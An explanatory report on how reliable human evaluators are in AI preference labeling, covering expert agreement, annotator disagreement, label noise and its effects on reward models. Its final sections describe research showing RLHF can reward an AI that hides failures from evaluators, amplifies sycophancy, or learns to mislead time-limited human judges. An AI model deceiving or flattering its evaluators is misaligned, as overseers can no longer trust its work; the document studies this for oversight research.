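Hiring experts is the natural response when ordinary evaluators can't check answers, but it is hard to measure how much this helps. For example, if doctors flag 12% of medical answers and crowd workers flag 4%, the doctors may know more, or they may just be more cautious about medical advice.

Agreement with experts can also be a misleading measure of skill, because experts make mistakes. Suppose that experts label 85% of answers correctly and crowd workers 75%, with independent errors and only two possible labels. The crowd workers would match an expert's label only 67.5% of the time, which understates their accuracy. Two experts would match each other only 74.5% of the time.

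A fair comparison of experts and non-experts would give both groups the same answers and check their labels against something other than expert opinion. Researchers can run a program against a full set of tests, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. Some factual claims can be checked against a reliable record. Medical advice is harder to check, since the only available standard is often the judgment of other doctors. Experts should have the largest advantage where a fault is invisible without training, and the smallest where any careful reader can see it, as with a reply in the wrong language.

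Expertise is also narrow compared with the range of topics AI users ask about. Imagine an expert who has a d′ of 2 in one field and 0.5 elsewhere, and a well-read generalist with a d′ of 1 throughout. When choosing between two answers, one of them faulty, the expert is right about 92% of the time in their field and 64% outside it, while the generalist is right 76% of the time. The expert is better overall only if more than about 43% of the comparisons fall in their field. Judging a single answer can also require expertise in several fields. A pharmacist reviewing a program that calculates prescriptions may notice a dangerous dose but miss the bug that doubles the dose.

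Experts can also share mistakes. Schmid and colleagues describe a prostate cancer trial in which several readers judged scans by an older version of the official criteria. The organisers had to retrain the readers and have them read the scans again. Averaging the original answers would not have removed the mistake, because several readers had made the same one.

The larger difficulty is that AI models increasingly produce work at or beyond the level of the people available to judge it. An evaluator can find a flaw in a proof they couldn't have written, but a subtle error in a long argument may take days to find. An expert who reads the argument for an hour may have a d′ close to zero for that error, even with a high d′ for students' mistakes.

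If an expert's d′ falls from 2 on easier answers to 0.2 on harder ones, the share of correct choices falls from 92% to about 56%. A majority vote of nine such experts, with independent errors, would be right about 64% of the time, still well below one expert's 92%. When experts can't find the error but must still choose, they are likely to pick the clearer or more confident answer.

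## Disagreement, unstable preferences and missing ground truth

Better training or more expert evaluators can help only if there is a correct answer. A patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and a biopsy can often show which. But if a user asks for a birthday poem and receives a funny one and a tender one, and two evaluators disagree about which is better, no test will show who is right. This lack of ground truth is the weakest point in the comparison between radiology and preference labeling.

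### Four reasons to disagree

Suppose a user asks how to lower their blood pressure and two evaluators prefer different answers. One evaluator may have made a factual error, such as overlooking a dangerous dose. They may have read the instruction differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and the other encouraging. Even if they read it the same way, they may have different values or tastes, for example about how much medical advice an AI model should give. Or one of them may have no settled preference and might choose the other answer tomorrow.

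When evaluators disagree because of a factual error or an unclear instruction, a company can correct the error or rewrite the instruction. When they disagree because their values differ, there is no error to correct, and the company has to decide whose values the model should follow. An evaluator with no preference needs a way to say so. These causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of research on annotator disagreement, points out that people from different groups may interpret an ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

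Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to count the causes in two collections of preference data, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators clashed over which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. These were the main ones:

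| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In one pair, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, so people would understandably disagree about which was better.

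Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. That is probably right for the necklace, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the annotators. An annotator who missed a false claim in the longer answer would make the same choice as one who enjoys long answers. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa of about 0.6).

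Different readings of the instruction are especially hard to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an evaluator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time, so repeating the question won't expose the misunderstanding. Giving people separate criteria may not be enough either. In a small study, *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators often mixed up correctness, relevance and consistency when scoring chatbots' answers, even though all three evaluators were academics on the research team.

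### What agreement can reveal

If one answer really is correct, agreement between evaluators gives a rough idea of their accuracy. Suppose that two evaluators are each right with probability p and make their errors independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

p = ½[1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 63% agreement rate between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset that Anthropic described in 2022. Putting 0.63 into the formula gives p = 0.755, so each person would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Wu estimates that the noise in the dataset is lower, at 10–15%. In a more recent test, Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. If the labels are 75.5% accurate and the errors are independent, those participants were right about 62% of the time.

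We can't use the formula alone to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Two people who are each right only 24.5% of the time would also agree 63% of the time, so we have to assume that people do better than chance. The formula also assumes that both evaluators are equally skilled. One evaluator who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 66% of the time would agree about as often as two who are each right 75.5% of the time.

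Differences in difficulty cause a larger problem. Suppose that half the pairs are so easy that both evaluators always get them right, and the other half are so hard that both guess. They agree on 75% of the pairs and each is right on 75%, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. Their errors aren't independent across the whole set because they all fall in the hard half.

Shared bias can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose two evaluators are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, so they agree on 68% of pairs. The mix of answers then changes so that in 20% of pairs, both evaluators always choose the wrong answer because it is long and impressive. They perform as before on the rest. Their agreement rises to 74%, but their accuracy falls to 64%. The formula would incorrectly show accuracy rising to 85%.

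Adding more evaluators who share a bias won't expose it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people feel about advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its human data into random halves. The overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. The average is therefore stable, which is what a company needs if it wants to know what people like, but individuals may still disagree, and the average could still be wrong if the question had a correct answer.

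### Agreement in recent preference data

Older preference datasets often have low agreement. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, and agreement among the people in PreferRead was similarly low. Agreement is higher in several datasets from 2026, but the tasks differ too much for this to show that evaluators have improved.

Part of the variation depends on how researchers count ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers dropped one who agreed less with the others, which raised the measured agreement but didn't show that this person was wrong. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two of them both chose a side, they usually chose the same one (average kappa 0.68).

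*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose an image instead of a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.49 with ties included. People in both studies seem to have disagreed largely about whether a difference was big enough to matter. If evaluators can't declare a tie, a near-tie can look like a conflict of opinion.

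Agreement also tends to be higher when the question leaves less room for interpretation. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which has reference answers and a written scoring guide, people agreed on about 80% of a small sample of legal comparisons. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems respond to physical risks, two experts passed or failed 400 responses by checking specific points, such as whether a response identified the source of the danger. Their agreement scores were all between 0.97 and 1, where 1 is complete agreement.

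Percentages can make agreement look more informative than it is. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), two annotators decided whether to accept each of 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, yet their kappa was 0. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

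Someone who accepts every pair will agree 99.5% of the time with anyone who accepts 99.5% of them, even if neither person looks at the pairs. The observed agreement therefore equals the agreement expected by chance. The pairs may all have been good, but measuring agreement can't show whether the annotators would have noticed a bad one.

A better test uses answers whose quality the researchers varied on purpose. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the output designed to be better 66.9% of the time. Leaving out any one annotator changed this figure by less than a percentage point, so the result did not depend on a single person. This figure is closer than agreement to a measure of accuracy, but only if the outputs designed to be better really are better. An output designed to be "good" could still suit a reader more than one designed to be "excellent".

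### Experts judging research proposals

Proposals for AI safety research are hard to judge because nobody can look up whether a proposed experiment will be useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers choosing between two proposals for the same question agreed with researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when researchers said after a discussion that they were strongly confident, others agreed with them 68% of the time. This is based on only 65 comparisons.

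For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. This figure applies only to these clearer cases, not to proposals in general. If every pair had a correct answer and the errors were independent, 77% agreement would mean an accuracy of about 87%, but nobody has carried out the projects to check.

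Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for such tasks, and that the researchers therefore looked for cases where people agree. This is a sensible way to test whether an AI model can predict expert opinion, but it would not reveal a mistake that most of the experts share.

The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. An AI model helped sort the transcripts by cause:

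| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will work elsewhere | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answers the question | 5% |
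| Other | 19% |

Misreading and not knowing about earlier work are ordinary errors, and together they explain about a quarter of the disagreements. Different expectations about facts are harder to classify. If one researcher thinks a technique will work on larger models and another doesn't, one of them is wrong, but nobody will know which until someone tries it, and the result may take years or never come.

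### The same person, asked twice

Asking the same person a question twice removes most or all of the effect of differences in values between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about the person. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

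They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". That gap is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The other 32% weren't all reversals, because they could also say that the two answers were about the same.

These people had more reason to care than most paid evaluators because the questions were their own, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. But ten people are too few to show how stable preferences are in general, and some may have remembered their earlier choices.

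Instability of this size would matter when companies interpret disagreement between people. Suppose two evaluators have identical preferences, but each chooses their usual favourite only 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, each would repeat 68% of their own choices and agree with the other 68% of the time. A company might then look for nonexistent differences in their values or backgrounds. To avoid this, it would need to measure how often people repeat their choices when shown the same pairs again.

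The search judges described earlier had guidelines, but they still labeled near-identical documents differently 15–24% of the time. According to Thomas and colleagues, the researchers who found this thought the judges might have forgotten the guidelines or changed their minds about what counted as relevant. In some collections, inconsistency increased with the time between judging the two copies. The inconsistency was large enough to change which search systems ranked higher.

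Judgements can also shift in a consistent direction. At Bing, judges' scores for pages from a website rose by about half a point out of 100 each time they saw that site again, and were about 2 points higher by the fifth time. Judges saw the pages in roughly random order, so the rise is more likely due to familiarity than to better pages.

A question can still have a right answer when people answer it inconsistently. Garland's radiologists contradicted their own earlier readings 20% of the time, though each patient either had the disease or didn't. A biopsy or later X-rays could show which reading was wrong. But when someone prefers a funny poem to a tender one on Monday and reverses that choice on Thursday, there may be no right answer.

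### When people defend a choice they didn't make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the alternative. In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes swapped the photographs before people explained their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu tried this with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, workers saw a new page with one answer under a heading that said they had selected it, and they were asked why it was better. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Workers explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 workers, 39 didn't report any.

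In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The worker chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the next page showed a worse answer that called Lucifer a planet. The worker praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Such cases are striking, but many of the other explanations were less clear. AI models sorted them by which answer they seemed to describe, with some human checking:

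| Worker's explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |
| Said that the answer was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |

More workers described the answer they had chosen than the one swapped in for it. They may have written from memory without rereading the page, or noticed something odd and decided not to complain. Forty percent of workers showed some awareness of the swaps, either by objecting during the task or in a questionnaire at the end. So although workers didn't report 91% of the swaps, the share they failed to notice is probably lower.

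The experiment shows that people often don't remember or check a choice they have just made, but the swap came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. Someone could choose the Venus answer for a good reason, forget the details and then accept the other answer without much thought. Ordinary labeling software records the first choice without swapping anything, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable.

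The page also made swaps hard to notice because it didn't show the two answers side by side or indicate whether the chosen one had been A or B. Professional evaluators can often see both answers while they explain their choice. The workers also had no personal stake in the outcome.

Wu argues that evaluators construct their preferences while answering, and also tested how deliberately swapped labels affect reward models. The human experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a confident written explanation may not describe why the person made the choice. This gives companies a reason to be careful with such explanations. Testing whether the preference itself was stable would have required asking the workers to choose again, which Wu lists as future work.

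### Bad labels or hard questions?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing the evaluators who contradicted themselves most. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Removing these evaluators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts.

This could happen because the two groups had different standards. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average. In an invented example, three of five consistent evaluators call a prompt harmful, but only one of five inconsistent evaluators does. All ten judge it harmless by six votes to four, but removing the inconsistent group changes the verdict to harmful by three to two.

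The result shows that the choice of evaluators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, because PluriHarms has no independent record of which prompts are harmful. Some verdicts would also change if the researchers removed the same number of people at random, since smaller groups have less stable majorities. Random removal wouldn't explain the difference in average ratings, but the scale might explain part of it, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent whether or not they read the prompts carefully.

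One person rated two sets of instructions for disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though they differed mainly in wording. At least one of those ratings looks like a mistake or a lapse of attention. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Other contradictions may come from the question. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no real opinion. The idea comes from political surveys in the 1960s, in which people's answers to the same question changed almost at random over time. Another person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The reply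 could seem either fair or evasive, so that person may have noticed different things each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 contradictions like these and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages don't show how common each kind is in the dataset, because the researchers chose only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. They also distinguished the two kinds partly by topic, so contradictions about greetings were likely to be classified as non-attitudes.

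They found that age, politics, psychological traits and similar information explained little or none of the inconsistency. They also found it among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation.

A company could distinguish careless evaluators from hard questions by having evaluators repeat both clear and close comparisons. Suppose two evaluators each judge 50 clear pairs and 50 close pairs twice. One reverses 12 choices of each kind, while the other reverses 1 clear choice and 23 close ones. A filter based on total reversals would treat them alike, since each reversed 24 choices. But the first evaluator is unreliable even when the answer is obvious, while the second may be careful and simply find the close pairs hard to decide. Removing the second evaluator's judgments would make people seem more certain than they are.

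### Which tasks have a right answer

Radiology's idea of an error applies well to facts, code, arithmetic and many instructions, because something other than another evaluator's opinion can settle disagreements about them, though rarely in full.

| What people judge | What can settle a disagreement | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Repeating the calculation | Which correct explanation is clearer |
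| Code | Running a full set of tests | Which working program is easier to maintain |
| Factual claims | A reliable record | Which true facts the user needed |
| Following instructions | Counting words or checking the format | What the user meant by "short" |
| Harmful content | Sometimes, evidence of what the advice leads to | How much risk is acceptable |
| Research proposals | Doing the research | Which problems matter most |
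| Tone and humour | Often only the user's reaction | Whose taste should count |

Most real comparisons contain both kinds of question. If one answer about blood pressure is warmer but recommends a dangerous dose, the dose is an error in the sense used in radiology, and the warmth is partly a matter of taste. A single preference label combines them, so when two evaluators disagree, one may have missed the dose, or both may have seen it and weighed it differently. If evaluators mark the dangerous dose separately, researchers can count how often they catch or miss it.

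A user's own choice can also be mistaken. Someone may prefer an answer because they believe a false claim in it, and would change their mind if they learned the truth. That is a factual error, even though it first appears as a preference. But if the user knows all the relevant facts and still prefers a tender poem to a funny one, an evaluator who prefers the funny one hasn't found a mistake.

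## How evaluator errors reach the reward model and the trained system

Random slips and shared mistakes look the same in a preference label, but they affect training differently.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose that evaluators would choose answer A with probability P if nobody ever slipped, and that each label has the same probability e of flipping to the other answer. The share of labels that favour A is then

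observed preference = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If the true preference for A is 90% and each label has a probability e of 0.2 of being flipped, only 74% of the labels favour A. Flips push every preference towards 50%, but they don't change which answer wins on average as long as e is below 0.5.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 90% preference is a gap of 2.2 points and a 74% preference is a gap of 1.05, so the reward model learns less than half of the true gap. Small gaps shrink less. A 60% preference looks like 56%, which keeps about three-fifths of its gap. (Time pressure, in the simple model described earlier, shrinks every gap by the same factor.)

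Flipped labels are also less informative. With 96 labels, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, roughly enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the 60% preference shows up as 55%, and distinguishing it from an even split takes a 5-point margin, or 384 labels. Near an even split, the information in each label is multiplied by (1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped.

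| Labels flipped | A 60% preference looks like | A 90% preference looks like | Labels needed for a close choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 90% | 1× |
| 10% | 58% | 82% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 56% | 74% | 2.8× |
| 25% | 55% | 70% | 4× |
| 40% | 52% | 58% | 25× |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a similar result for training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. For a simple class of models, their upper limit on the error grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the limit the same therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, as in the table.

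Estimates of label noise in real data vary widely, so it is hard to say which row of the table applies. For HH-RLHF, the previous section gave estimates of 10–15% and about 25%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. A close choice needs up to twice as many labels at 10–15% noise as it would without noise, and about 20 times as many at 39%. These methods may also count some differences in taste as noise.

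### When evaluators make the same mistakes

If three evaluators are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all err on the same items, the majority vote is still right only 75% of the time.

A majority vote can be less accurate than each of the people voting. Suppose three evaluators judge ten pairs. Ana and Ben are both wrong about the first pair, Ben and Carla about the second, and Ana and Carla about the third. Each of them is right about eight pairs, but the majority is right about only seven. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority vote's error rate is never more than twice the voters' average error rate.

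Adding evaluators helps only with items that most people get right. In another invented example, evaluators are right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 40% of the time on the 15% of pairs that contain a tempting wrong answer. A single evaluator is right 74% of the time overall. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 85%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary pairs and wrong on the tempting ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of situations where most voters are wrong as the number of voters grows.

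AI judges can share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 AI models answered multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote may still have beaten the average model, and a company without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best. But a vote among 15 models that share mistakes is clearly much less reliable than a vote among 15 independent ones.

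*JABER* (2026) is a method for checking labels from people and AI models. As it collects more judgements, it estimates how likely the label is to be correct and how likely the judges are to share a bias.

A reward model can't correct a fault that evaluators never notice. Suppose evaluators compare a sound answer with one that is better written but contains a dangerous false claim. The better writing should raise the faulty answer's score by half a point, and the false claim should lower it by 3 points. Evaluators who notice the claim choose the sound answer 92% of the time, and those who miss it do so 38% of the time. If 20% notice, evaluators choose the sound answer 49% of the time overall, and the reward model scores the two almost equally. If nobody notices, the reward model scores the faulty answer half a point higher, however many labels the company collects.

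### Flipping labels on purpose

In the experiment with the swapped answers, Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained two models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 2 billion. Before training, Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

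The reward signal was measured as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Curves fitted to the results suggest that flipping about 16% of the labels halves this gap in the smaller model, compared with 33% in the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model prefers the same answer as the evaluator, barely changed at low flip rates. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

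Accuracy doesn't fully reflect the damage that wrong labels do to a reward model, because it measures only which answer the model scored higher, not by how much. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that, across several datasets, accuracy held up well as more labels were flipped, but the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. A company that checks only accuracy could easily overlook this change.

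A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer can rescale the scores. A more worrying result is that with 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely fell because some choices went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened even if Wu had retrained the model on clean labels in a different order.

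The larger model's 33% is also higher than the flip formula allows. If a model fitted its labels perfectly, 25% flips would halve even the smallest gaps, and larger gaps would halve with fewer flips. The larger model may not have fully fitted the clean labels in its single pass through the data. Wu also had no results between 30% and 50%, so the exact halving point depends on the fitted curve.

Wu found that reversing labels did far more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs after the first reversal and on 23% after the second.

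This matters because evaluators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but the test was harsher than ordinary human error. If evaluators couldn't tell the answers apart in the closest 30% of pairs, they would choose wrongly about half the time, flipping about 15% of all labels, and the flips would cancel out. Reversing every close label trains the model consistently in the wrong direction, more like a systematic error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared three milder kinds of artificial noise and found that they did similar harm at the same noise rate.

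That study also measured how label noise affects the final language model. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where labels contain no information.

Scores on standard tests of reward models show a similarly slow decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the RewardBench score from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. A random label is right about half the time, so these conditions correspond to flipping roughly 12.5% and 25% of the labels.

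Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on unflipped labels scored these picks lower as the share of flipped labels increased, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of answers available. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but any scoring system would show a rise, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

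All the flips were artificial, so the experiment shows how reward models respond to wrong labels, not how many labels people get wrong or which ones. Wu used a single dataset and did not run full reinforcement learning. Commercial reward models typically have 7 billion parameters or more, which may make them more robust than the ones Wu tested.

### Training that allows for noise

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can correct for it. Chowdhury and colleagues change the penalty that each label contributes during training:

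corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1 point above answer B. The ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a label that favours A and 1.31 for one that favours B. With a label error rate of e = 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.02 and 1.65. If A is the true choice, 80% of labels will favour A and 20% will favour B, so the average corrected penalty is 0.31, the same as the ordinary penalty with clean labels.

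The correction removes the average distortion but can't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs more labels. It also depends on a good estimate of the error rate e. If 74% of labels favour A, the true preference for A is 80% if e is 0.1, 90% if e is 0.2 and 100% if e is 0.26. In their proof, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that e is known and is the same for every pair. In practice, they choose the value that works best in tests.

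A single error rate is unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on some pairs than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, based on the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model being trained scores them. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no influence on training. Above 50%, the method treats the label as reversed.

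This is closer to how people err, but using the model's own predictions to decide which labels to doubt is somewhat circular. A careful evaluator who disagrees with the model could look careless. Xu and colleagues also assume that people first form a correct preference and that something external, such as a distraction, then corrupts the label. An evaluator who mistakenly believes that reheating makes old rice safe doesn't fit this assumption, because the label records exactly what they meant.

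*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats bad labels as outliers among mostly good ones. In simulated movement tasks with three kinds of artificial noise, its method nearly always did better than ordinary training. The method should work well when a few evaluators click at random, but not when most evaluators make the same mistake, because the resulting bad labels aren't outliers.

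Developers could also keep only the pairs on which evaluators agree. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tried this with human judgements of simulated figures learning to stand, walk and run. Doing so didn't meaningfully improve the results, though it might for written answers.

### How training enlarges a small bias

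A small shared bias in the labels can become a large one in the trained model. In the simplest theory, if β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best compromise between two kinds of answer is

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

In the earlier example, strain among evaluators turns an even split into 53 to 47 in favour of comforting answers. The reward model therefore learns to score comforting answers 0.12 points higher. If the starting model gives comforting answers half the time, the trained model gives them 77% of the time when β is 0.1 and 92% of the time when β is 0.05. Real training rarely reaches this ideal compromise, and answers differ in many ways at once, but the example shows that training can amplify a three-point bias in the labels.

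Random flips have a milder effect in the same formula. They shrink the gaps, so the model changes less than it should, but on average still in the right direction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a little training makes an AI model more likely to agree with users who are wrong if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. In their computer experiments, these reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setting they tried. They worked out the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing this tendency. A developer can apply such a penalty only to a bias they already know about, and only if they can tell which answers show it.

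### When evaluators judge what they can't see

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object illustrates a more general problem, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that evaluators see only part of what the AI did, infer what probably happened, and prefer the outcome with the higher expected value.

Suppose a successful software installation is worth 10 points and a failed one −10, and the evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows no errors, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so they value it at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. A failure that leaves no error in the log therefore earns 6 points, while a failure with a visible error earns −10. Lang and colleagues proved that even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF rewards the behavior that looks best to the evaluator,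 even if other behavior is better.

The evaluator in this example is attentive and reasons sensibly, but Casper and colleagues point out that limited time, attention or care can have the same effect as a hidden log, even when all the information is available. For example, an evaluator might skip the last paragraph of an answer.

If developers knew exactly what evaluators believed, they could interpret the feedback correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea by treating each judgement as a judgement of what the evaluator thought the AI had done. For the robot hand, a high score would then count in favour of real grasping. The work is theoretical so far, and Lang and colleagues show that feedback can still fit several different goals even when the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

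### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge a model's outputs before and after the model is trained with RLHF. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing an AI model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers got the correct answers from readers without a time limit for the reading task and from full sets of software tests for the programming task.

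| Task | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The error rates were high even before RLHF. In the reading task, the evaluators did only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50% errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read them properly in three minutes.

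After RLHF, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. When the model was wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted the later output more often. In the programming task, they accepted 47.9% of these wrong programs after RLHF, up from 29.6% before.

Less effort doesn't seem to explain the increase in errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the task and reward model, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors on the later outputs, so the result doesn't depend on a few careless people.

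The study didn't compare time limits, so it can't show how many errors more time would have prevented. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people checking AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

### The critique

The main objection to the study concerns how the researchers trained the models. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who had planned to build on the work, raised it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

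The code for the reading task cut the passages to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. When asked whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, another AI model, GPT-4o, answered no in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward almost nothing except a convincing argument.

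The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the reward again rose while true accuracy fell slightly. Next, they switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. True accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

To see which change mattered, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so much of the improvement came from the full passages. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the earlier fall also depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

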